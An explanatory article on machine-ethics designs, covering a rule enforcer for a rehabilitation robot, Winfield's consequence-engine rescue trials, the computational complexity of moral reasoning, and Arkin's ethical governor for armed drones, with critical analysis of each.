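Suppose a patient stops after seven of ten repetitions. In the monitoring step, the program determines from the camera data that two conditions are true, that the patient is not exercising and has done too few repetitions. In the analysis step, it checks these conditions against the rules, which the developers have translated into a mathematical model that a computer can run. In the planning step, it produces an obligation to encourage the patient. In the execution step, it converts the obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's own control software, which carries them out.

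The separation lets developers upload new rules without rewriting the rest of the robot's software. For example, a centre could change when the robot calls a nurse without changing the exercise programme.

But the control software gives the enforcer's tasks precedence over those it had already planned. If the mission software has planned to stop for severe pain and S2 requires encouragement, the robot could give encouragement instead of stopping. Developers who handle emergencies outside the rules would need to ensure that the rules cannot override the emergency response.

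The monitoring step also involves moral choices. The enforcer treats a room as too warm from 26°C, which affects whether the robot asks a patient who values privacy to leave the door open. "Highly distressed" also needs a threshold, which is much harder to set. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. This would avoid a sudden change at 26°C, but someone would still have to decide how much distress justifies opening the curtains.

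De Sanctis and colleagues assume the rules are complete and call a situation "ethics-respectful" if it triggers none of them. A patient who silently keeps exercising despite pain meets this definition, because S2 doesn't apply while the patient is still exercising and the only other training rule applies to patients who complain of being tired. Calling this situation ethics-respectful is plausible only if something outside the rules monitors the patient for pain. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that missing rules could let the robot act unethically.

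### What the evaluation tested

The full set has nine rules, covering training, meals, privacy and requests for patients' data. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts about the rules, then generated 750 test cases by giving the conditions random values. A test program, not the robot's sensors, supplied these values. The enforcer selected the obligation that the rules required in every case.

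The robot received its instruction after 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. Such a delay hardly matters when the task is to encourage someone or call a nurse. Running the model of the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that average time.

To see how the method scales, they built 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each set. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would roughly quadruple it. For around half the sets, it stayed below 300 milliseconds. The largest sets had 1,200 clauses, while the rehabilitation robot's rules have 23, so speed is unlikely to limit a care robot of this kind.

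They also ran S2 on ARI, a humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked on its screen how to proceed. The prototype does not yet implement delays or deadlines, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest.

The 750 matches are good evidence that the enforcer follows its rules when it receives correct information, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from those rules. For example, encouraging a patient in pain would count as a pass if the robot had not yet encouraged that patient. The tests also leave out mistakes in perception, such as a camera that miscounts repetitions or a robot that mishears "it hurts".

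The rule for starting a session shows how little this kind of test can reveal about a rule's content. If a patient values privacy and the room is too warm, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open, but the published rule adds that if the robot has not asked permission, it does nothing. Taken literally, this means the robot asks only if it has already asked. The word "not" is probably a slip, since the other rules for starting a session are written as if the robot does ask, and the condition may be correct in the software. If the software contained the same slip, the expected answers would contain it too, and every test could still pass.

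Interviews with experts were the main check on the rules' content. The experts generally considered the rules correct and effective, and their suggestions led to changes, including the rule for patients who complain of being tired. They disagreed about why the robot should not share a patient's data without consent. Two thought this protected autonomy, while another considered it only a legal requirement, and the developers adopted the legal explanation.

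All four experts worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC methods. They were well placed to find a badly formed rule or a missing principle, but they were not patients, nurses or physiotherapists. A physiotherapist reading S2 might well have asked what happens when a patient is in pain from the start. Under Townsend and colleagues' method, users, carers and health practitioners should help write the rules. The developers of the home robot that calls emergency support worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to define its tasks.

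Even if patients were consulted beforehand, their preferences would still differ. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that developers cannot settle every ethical preference before deployment, because preferences vary between people and change over time. They propose that systems negotiate such preferences while running, within fixed legal and safety limits. The rehabilitation rules already allow for a few preferences, such as exercising in silence. A patient who wants the nurse called at the first sign of pain would need another rule, while one who dislikes fuss might prefer to try another repetition first. If the robot negotiated this with each patient, the centre would still have to decide how much pain a patient may ignore.

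## Choosing by simulated consequences

A rule with exceptions covers only the situations its writers thought of. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, instead built robots with a *consequence engine*, which predicts the results of each available action and uses them to choose one. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, published by Robohub, he says it is practical to start with consequences because a robot can estimate them with a simulator. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with duty-based or virtue ethics.

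Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe the engine as a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary control software. It repeats these steps:

1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby.
2. The engine simulates one of the robot's possible actions and predicts where everyone will end up.
3. An evaluator scores how dangerous the outcome is for the robot and for each other person.
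4. Once the engine has simulated every action, a separate layer of safety and ethical logic compares the scores and tells the control software which actions to favour.

The robot can work without the engine, which changes the control software's choice only where necessary.

### The hole in the ground

In the standard example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. If the robot moves ahead and to the right, it will bump into the person at low speed before she falls in. The slides for *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) score each outcome from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous). The last column adds the two scores.

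| Robot's action | Robot | Person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Someone must choose a rule for using the scores to decide what the robot should do. The 2014 paper's rule puts the human first. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. A different rule would be to add the two scores and choose the action with the lowest total. Here both rules lead to "ahead right". In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) describes that action both as the least unsafe for the human and as having the lowest combined value, as if the two descriptions were equivalent.

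Suppose instead that the collision would badly damage the robot, raising its own score for "ahead right" from 4 to 9 and the total to 13. The sum rule then selects turning left or standing still, which total 10 each, and the person falls into the hole. The human-first rule still selects "ahead right" because her score for that action is still 4. Both rules use the same predictions, so the moral choice is in the line of code that combines the scores.

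Under the sum rule, the robot abandons her because a point of damage to the robot counts the same as a point of danger to a person. A designer could give more weight to the points for danger to her. If they counted double, "ahead right" would total 17 and standing still would total 20, so the robot would save her.

The human-first rule has drawbacks too. It would make a care robot wreck itself to spare a patient a bump that scored 1, and the robot could then no longer remind the patient to take the evening tablet. As written, the rule also gives no way to choose between two actions that are equally good for the person, even if one destroys the robot.

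Winfield and colleagues point out that their rule resembles Asimov's first law, but they don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Their robot avoids one problem with that law, its unlimited duty to prevent harm, because it considers only the people it can track and, in the experiments, only the next ten seconds.

### Rescue trials with small robots

The team tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had the engine, and others stood in for people. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The stand-ins could not detect it and drove straight towards it, but turned aside to avoid collisions.

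The engine ran every half second. Its simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so each cycle allowed around 300 seconds of simulated time. That was enough to simulate the next ten seconds for each of about 30 actions, which were moves to different points on a grid.

In the first trial, the rescuer was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it had one stand-in to protect. It left its route, drove into the stand-in's path so that the stand-in turned away, and then continued to its own goal. It succeeded in every run.

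The third trial had two stand-ins, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield's blog post of 2014, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In videos of the failed runs, the rescuer sets off towards one stand-in, then turns towards the other, and reaches neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine made a fresh choice every half second and kept no record of the previous one. The successes depended partly on chance, since small differences in starting position and timing could make one stand-in appear to be in danger first.

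The robot failed because the engine evaluated single actions rather than whole rescues. The scores for the stand-ins were not the problem. Rescuing either one would have been better than rescuing neither, and Winfield writes that there was clearly time to rescue one.

The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the stand-ins, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it. That is reasonable for the question of whom to save, but less so for whether to finish a rescue already begun. The 2015 slides describe the simple solution, sticking to the first decision, as "just as bad". That seems too harsh, because a robot that stuck to its choice would probably have saved someone in many of the 14 failed runs, although it might also have kept chasing a stand-in that was already safe. Another option is to change course only when a different action is better by some margin.

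### Four experiments with humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, used such a margin in a study with two Nao humanoids, one of which stood in for a human. The arena had two tables, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot inferred from the other's gaze which table it was heading for. It then simulated going to each table and to three points along the other robot's predicted path.

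The robot calculated how safe each of them would be from their predicted distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

This gives 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and about 0.92 at 50 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

The robot then gave each action a score. If the human's predicted safety was 0.75 or less, the score equaled that predicted safety. Otherwise, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the action obeyed an order. The robot switched to the highest-scoring action only if its score was at least 0.2 above the next best.

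The same program ran in all four experiments:

| Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal was the dangerous table, and the human stand-in stood still and gave no order | Went to the safe table |
| The stand-in ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The stand-in walked towards the dangerous table | Stopped it by blocking its path, then continued to its own goal |
| The stand-in ordered it to the safe table, then walked towards the dangerous one | Blocked the stand-in's path first, then obeyed |

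These results match the order of Asimov's laws. Vanderelst and Winfield state that the robot considers its own safety only if this does not lead to harm to the human or disobedience, but their formula doesn't guarantee that. Suppose nobody has given an order, and one action would leave the human's safety at 0.70, while a second would raise it to 0.95 but leave the robot's own safety at 0.10. The first action scores 0.70. The second scores at most 0.10, because only the robot's safety counts once the human's safety is above 0.75. The robot would therefore choose the action that is worse for the human. Vanderelst and Winfield report no trial of this choice. Adding a large enough constant to the score whenever the human's safety is above 0.75 would fix the problem.

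The formula contains the robot's ethics, and in a separate study the same researchers found it surprisingly easy to make an ethical robot behave competitively or aggressively. But keeping the ethical layer separate from the control software makes the layer easier to inspect and formally verify.

Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports a further test in which two Nao robots, standing in for humans, headed for danger. The rescuer changed course partway in three of five runs, so the margin of 0.2 did not eliminate the dithering. He also notes that the rescuer would favour the slower of the two stand-ins, an unintended side effect of how it selects actions. This is probably because it ignores any point it cannot reach before the stand-in does.

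### Wrong predictions and short horizons

Both rescuers predicted that the stand-in e-pucks would keep moving in a straight line. Their paths weren't quite straight, but the engine updated its prediction every half second, and the error shrank as the rescuer got closer. Frequent updates help only while a robot can still change course, so they wouldn't help a care robot that had already handed over the wrong tablet.

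Rough predictions can still be useful. In another experiment in Winfield's 2018 paper, a robot with the engine travelled along a corridor among five robots that had only simple obstacle avoidance. It travelled slightly farther than it would have by only reacting to obstacles, but none of the others came within its safety radius. Prediction is harder when the other robot is also predicting. When two robots with engines approached each other, they passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, and they turned into each other's path, as pedestrians sometimes do.

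The e-puck team also supplied much of what a working robot would have to find out for itself. An overhead tracking system located the robots, the simulator ran on a laptop, and the programmers had entered the hole's position in advance. The robot could not respond to changes in its surroundings.

A ten-second simulation is long enough to predict a fall into a hole, but too short for a missed dose that will cause severe harm after eight hours. Within ten seconds, the only effect of reminding the patient again is annoyance, so the robot would always wait. At the e-puck simulator's speed, simulating eight hours would take 48 seconds per action, which is easily fast enough for a reminder robot. The difficult part is predicting what a patient will do and feel over that time.

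### Deciding which effects count

A consequence engine scores only the effects that its designers have programmed it to predict. The e-puck and Nao rescue robots mainly evaluated how close someone would come to a hazard. They did not predict whether a collision would frighten someone or break a frail patient's hip.

Artificial intelligence researchers call a version of this difficulty the *frame problem*. A machine has to identify the effects that matter without checking every effect its action might have. A care robot that repeats a reminder may get the patient to take his tablet, but it may also embarrass him in front of a visitor, make him less willing to listen tomorrow or wake the man in the next bed. The robot cannot solve this by simulating more effects, because a simulation doesn't show which of them are morally important. Somebody has to decide which effects count, such as the loss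 of the neighbour's sleep.

Some considerations are hard to express as outcomes. For example, the person walking towards the hole may know about it and intend to climb in. In some of the experiments Winfield described in 2018, the robot could call out "danger!" If the stand-in replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it as responsible and did not intervene. This gives some weight to a person's own choice, but through a rule that turns off the rescue, not through a predicted consequence. The Robohub article quotes a comment that makes a similar point about the design as a whole, that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration and its makers need not claim that it can choose the right action all things considered.

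### How quickly the calculation grows

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation different moral theories require. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the number grows exponentially, even a much faster computer can solve only slightly larger problems.

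Stenseke explains this with a salad bar. Someone wants the best-tasting salad, but the taste of a combination doesn't follow from the tastes of its ingredients. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, for example, may be delicious separately but horrible together. With 30 ingredients, there are 2³⁰ − 1 possible salads, or more than a billion. Imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

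Actions combine in the same way. Stenseke first assumes the easiest case, in which the machine can look up the correct moral value of any outcome. Finding the best of *n* single actions then takes *n* lookups. If a plan can be any set of one or more actions, finding the best plan takes 2ⁿ − 1 lookups. If the order of actions also matters, the number grows even faster. The table applies these counts to a machine that can test 60 plans a second, the rate at which the e-puck simulated single actions.

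| Available actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 (a quarter of a second) | 64 (about a second) |
| 10 | 1,023 (17 seconds) | 9,864,100 (nearly two days) |

Real machines also have to work out the outcomes. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. If the machine can observe only part of a changing world and must plan for an unlimited future, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case.

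Following rules seems to take much less computation than simulating consequences, because a robot can look up a stored action almost instantly. Stenseke replies that the robot must first classify the situation correctly, and the stored action must be right every time that situation occurs. For a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways. Virtue ethics, in his account, depends on learning, and a machine may need an impractical number of examples or receive misleading ones. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

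Researchers disagree about how much less computation it takes to apply rules than to weigh consequences. Reynolds found in 2005 that both consequentialist and duty-based evaluation take exponential time in the worst case, according to a review of earlier work in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022). Lindner and colleagues found in 2020 that a machine can check a plan against some duty-based principles in time proportional to the plan's size, but that the utilitarian check is far harder, partly because it requires knowing whether any other plan would have turned out better.

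Stenseke and Balkenius also compared three programs in a simulated world of ten situations, where each action had a fixed value between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and then searched its records for the best one each time a situation recurred. Another accepted any action with a positive value and was faster, but got worse results. The third found the best action and stored it as a rule for that situation. It did as well as the full search with about a twentieth of the computation. This is encouraging for designers who want to calculate consequences in advance and give the robot only the resulting rules. But the programs learned by trying every action, including the harmful ones, which a robot on a ward cannot do.

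Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) reached a related conclusion less formally, arguing that machine ethics can make ethical behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. Even a machine with unlimited computing speed would need to know which outcomes were better, and people disagree about that.

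Neither argument rules out a useful moral machine. Stenseke's results mostly concern finding the best possible answer in the worst case, and a nurse doesn't find the best possible answer either. A hospital would want to know how well the robot chooses in the time available.

### What restricting the domain changes

Restricting the domain helps most by reducing the number of plans. Complexity results describe what happens as a problem grows, but a reminder robot with four actions can test all 64 ordered plans in about a second. If the robot can repeat actions, the number rises again. Choosing one of four actions every hour for 12 hours gives 4¹², or nearly 17 million, possible sequences, which would take more than three days to test at the same rate. Its designers could have it consider each hour separately, but it would then miss plans such as waiting until noon, when the patient's daughter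 visits and usually persuades him.

A narrow domain may also make people easier to predict. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot's model of a human needs to be only as complex as the robot and its task require. They cite RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the body to estimate a person's comfort while lifting them from bed. The argument is convincing for lifting, where much of what matters is physical. But a robot that handles refusals needs to predict whether another reminder will persuade a patient or anger him, and limiting the robot to a few actions doesn't make that easier. All the rescue experiments used robots in place of people, and Winfield wrote in 2025 that no real-world ethical robots existed.

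Prediction is even harder for an armed drone. The two robots that turned into each other's path were not trying to mislead each other, but a drone's opponents have reason to make its predictions fail.

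## Prohibitions and obligations in an armed drone

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an armed drone whose ethical governor checks prohibitions first and estimates the consequences of an attack only if the rules allow it. No military advantage can outweigh a prohibition, whereas under the Andersons' learned principle enough harm can override a patient's wishes.

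The governor is named after James Watt's, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a "bolt-on" component between the robot's control software and its actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. It allows or blocks each action the control software proposes. In the simulations, the control software proposed firing at every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

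### What a constraint record contains

The governor's rules are records called constraints. This one, slightly abridged, protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
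| Logical form | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

The software tests the logical form of each rule and uses the description to explain a refusal to the operator. One description bans attacks on cultural property, but its logical form bans attacks on anyone near such property. The logical form would therefore protect a soldier standing beside a museum even from a weapon that could not damage the building. Someone also had to choose what distance counts as "near".

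The governor stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply to every mission, and changing its contents requires authorisation from two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, a commander's instructions about when and where to use force on a particular mission. Staff can therefore load new orders before each flight without changing the stored laws.

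The laws of war contain only prohibitions. The rules of engagement can add more prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked "kill zone", and they contain every obligation to fire. Because the two sets of rules are separate, a commander can add a class of targets but cannot remove a hospital's protection just by writing a new order.

### The order of the checks

Before the checks begin, people must have authorised lethal force, established a military need for it and accepted responsibility. The governor then works through four steps:

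1. **Identification.** It compares the drone's certainty about the target with a threshold set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the drone holds fire and may move to get a better view.
2. **Prohibitions.** If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** At least one obligation to fire must apply. Otherwise, the drone continues its mission without firing.
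4. **Harm to civilians.** The software searches for a weapon and a release position that will destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm.

The third step is unusual because most rules allow whatever they don't forbid. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, requires an obligation because it makes clear who authorised the killing and on what grounds. The requirement also means that the drone holds fire if a commander forgets an obligation, although it may still attack if a programmer forgets a prohibition.

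In the fourth step, the software starts with the most effective weapon and considers every release position from which it would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one that would cause the least harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, it considers the next weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the drone does not fire. The group's first version of the main procedure went straight from this search to "engage target", although the accompanying text provided for a refusal. The version in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* includes the refusal.

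This search stops at the first weapon that causes an acceptable amount of harm, even if a smaller weapon would harm nobody.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. In one scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software proposes an attack. The governor receives as input that the target is identified, in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. It blocks the attack because the designers had classified the cemetery as a landmark. The scenario is based on a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

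The governor reached the same result as the American commanders, but the funeral was not a factor. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, the prohibition would not have applied, and the drone would then have checked whether it was obligated to fire.

In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The rules of engagement oblige it to attack convoys. The software searches for a position to drop a 500-pound guided bomb and rejects one that would damage the hospital. It selects a position that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the people in the taxi.

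A table decides whether those deaths are acceptable. It relates the target's military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), to the civilian harm the drone may cause:

| Military necessity | No harm | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
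| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The convoy has a necessity of 2, and the possible deaths in the taxi count as low harm, so the governor allows the attack. At a necessity of 1, it would have rejected the bomb. As Arkin explained to Weng in *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017), a person assigns the necessity. The decision therefore depends on whether that person enters 1 or 2, and on a table whose values the designers call hypothetical.

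The published account of the scenarios is inconsistent about the targets' necessity level. It first describes their necessity as relatively low, at level 2, but later describes the convoy's as moderate. Changing the level from 2 to 3 doesn't affect the taxi's fate, but it might affect the apartment building's, because level 3 allows medium harm and the table has no death count separating medium harm from high.

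The three groups of civilians also have different kinds of protection. A prohibition protects the hospital at every level of necessity, but only the table protects the apartment building, so the drone could bomb it at level 5. People in an undamaged building could still die, because the simulated bomb damages structures within 500 feet but can kill civilians within 2,000 feet.

The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles, which might have spared the taxi. Each had a civilian damage radius of only 20 feet, but its chance of destroying a small convoy was 20%, compared with 90% for the bomb. If the shots were independent, firing all four would have raised that chance to about 59%. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, but under the published procedure the software would never compare the two weapons, because the bomb had already passed.

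### Restricting weapons as "guilt" rises

The governor checks an attack beforehand. Afterwards, another component, the *ethical adaptor*, compares the damage the drone predicted with the damage that its sensors or people on the ground report. If the damage is worse than predicted, the adaptor adds to a running score called guilt, although Arkin and colleagues make clear that the robot feels nothing. The score never falls during a mission, and as it rises, the adaptor disables the drone's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At a maximum score, it disables them all until an operator overrides it or people review the mission.

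In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter drops a bomb after predicting no civilian harm. It kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor calculates:

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death adds 1 point. Underestimating the deaths by one level adds 50, and underestimating structural damage by one level adds 25. The factor of 0.75 applies to a mission of medium importance. For an important mission it would be 0.5, so the same deaths would produce less guilt. The score of 57.75 disables the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with a Hellfire missile and again causes more harm than it predicted, which raises its guilt score to the maximum of 100.

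The designers chose these weights arbitrarily, and the resulting score depends much more on surprise than on harm. If the helicopter had correctly predicted the two deaths and the damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the attack would have added at most 1.5 points. After 66 such attacks and 132 civilian deaths, the score would be at most 99, while a single friendly casualty would raise it to the maximum.

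The adaptor is still a useful safeguard against bad predictions. A drone that keeps misjudging the effects of its bombs should stop dropping them, and the adaptor can enforce this before anyone knows why the predictions were wrong. But it can't respond to deaths that neither the sensors nor people on the ground detect.

### Who accepts responsibility

The *responsibility advisor* is a program for the people who send the drone on its mission. The operator logs in, selects a mission, reads a plain-language description of each obligation to fire and accepts the obligations one by one. The operator then reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training and types their name to accept responsibility. The program is meant to answer the objection that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes.

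The advisor also handles overrides. One operator can stop an attack, but firing against the governor's decision requires two authorised people, and the system notifies military lawyers. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to omit the override that permits firing, so that people could only make the drone hold fire. That would fit better with a design that treats prohibitions as inviolable. Many people seem to accept robots refusing orders. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports that 59% of participants in the project's survey thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical, but the typical participant was a young man with a positive attitude to robots.

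In the design, the override signal reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor withdraws permission just as an operator signals to stop an attack, the signal would restore permission. The required second person should catch this error, but separate signals for "fire" and "do not fire" would prevent it.

An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user and confirmed that it displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test didn't cover whether real operators would read them carefully or follow the law more often as a result.

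### Double intention and double effect

The governor's search for a less harmful attack applies the principle of *double intention*, from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. The principle builds on the older doctrine of *double effect*, which can excuse harm to civilians if the harm is unintended and not excessive. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce that harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expressed the older doctrine in a logic that a computer can check. An action passes if it meets four conditions:

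- It is not forbidden.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set margin.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- The harm is not a means to the benefit.

They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action, but they left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would do if things were different.

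To test whether a harm is a means, the program removes everything involved in the harm from its description of the world and checks whether the benefit still follows. If it doesn't, the harm was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. In one version, the agent can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. If that person were not there, diverting the trolley would still save the two, so the death is a side effect and the action passes. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it. Without that person, nothing would stop the trolley, so the death is a means and the action fails.

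By this test, the deaths in the taxi are a side effect, because the bomb would destroy the convoy even if the taxi were not there. If the drone instead dropped the bomb so that the wrecked taxi blocked the road and trapped the convoy, the formal doctrine would forbid the strike, because the plan depends on the taxi. The governor has no such test, so it would count the passengers' deaths as civilian harm in the same way in both cases.

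The formal doctrine has the opposite weakness. It is applied to one action at a time, so it could permit a strike that kills the passengers even if releasing the bomb from another position would spare them. The governor's search would find that position. A designer could combine the two by applying the test of means to every position searched. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program took up to about three seconds per scenario, so it would have to be much faster to check hundreds of positions in flight.

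Combining them would also require information about the drone's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill it. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically, so a checker would need access to their intentions to tell them apart. In the trolley simulations, the intention was easy to identify because the programmers supplied an obligation to save the two people and the program derived the intention from it. Identifying it would be much harder with control software that had learned its behaviour from data.

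### What the simulations assumed

The two scenarios showed that the governor can block an attack when it receives the right facts, and can choose a release position that satisfies its rules. They did not test whether a drone could obtain those facts. Park, in *Ronald C. Arkin*, notes that Arkin's 2009 book on the design starts by supposing that all the other necessary technologies exist.

The most important assumption is that the drone can identify targets accurately. Arkin and colleagues describe this as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though Arkin expects machines to eventually do it better than soldiers. In the funeral scenario, the simulation had already identified the people in the cemetery as enemy soldiers. A real drone would have to distinguish soldiers from relatives and villagers, and if it mistook a group of civilians in an open field for soldiers, the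 cemetery rule would not protect them.

The governor also treats identification as settled once the drone's certainty reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and the drone is 90% certain that a group of ten people are soldiers. An attack would then have a one in ten chance of killing ten civilians, an average of one civilian death per attack. The search in the fourth step counts only harm to bystanders, so it would record no expected civilian deaths if nobody else was nearby. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program cannot handle uncertainty.

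### What became of the design

Arkin began work on the design in 2006 with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. In his 2007 report, quoted in Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), he called the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In his final report to the Army, he wrote that the project had met all its goals. He later told *Communications of the ACM* that researchers hand in such projects and "get little or no feedback", and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design.

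In the interview with Weng, Arkin said the project ended around 2010 and he had not intended the system for use in the field. He recommended using such systems only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and only in wars between states, not against insurgents. That would rule out the war in Afghanistan, where the funeral took place.

The project may have had more influence on the debate about autonomous weapons than on the weapons themselves. In a comment published with Park's synopsis, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston called the book indispensable to both sides of that debate. But he argued that the research had helped ease the consciences of people who want to minimise their own side's casualties and maximise the enemy's.

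Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, which makes their feelings harder to read and can damage their relationship with a carer. The new version monitors the patient and carer and has a robot intervene if, for example, they start to yell at each other or one begins to walk out. Its rules come from occupational therapy guides instead of the laws of war. In 2017, the group was testing it with people aged 50 or over, but not yet with Parkinson's patients. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a further project on how robots can reconcile ethical theories that recommend different actions.

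The health care version also has an identification problem. Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognising when someone's dignity is threatened, especially the patient's. The robot has few cues when the patient's face is stiff.

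## Whether a machine can apply the laws of war

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do. His case for a drone with an ethical governor doesn't require the machine to be perfect.

The standard for both is international humanitarian law, which governs how people fight. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists three of its requirements. Under *distinction*, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. Under *proportionality*, they must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

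### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The argument has four steps:

1. Soldiers break the laws of war, often because they are angry, afraid or under stress.
2. A machine has no such emotions and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target.
3. Programmers can encode the laws of war, and sensors will eventually identify targets better than soldiers can.
4. A machine could therefore commit fewer violations, and fewer civilians would die.

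For the first step, Arkin relies mainly on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Some of the other answers differed between the two services:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
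| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

These figures are good evidence that training alone does not produce reliable conduct. They also give some support to Arkin's claim about emotion, since troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants. But most of the answers concern attitudes, and "mistreating" meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property without need. Arkin quotes no rate of unlawful killing, which he would need to compare troops with an armed drone.

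The troops were also fighting insurgents. Arkin lists the lack of a clearly defined enemy among the causes of war crimes, and a machine would also have difficulty identifying the enemy. He has since recommended using such machines only in wars between states, which excludes the kind of war his main evidence comes from.

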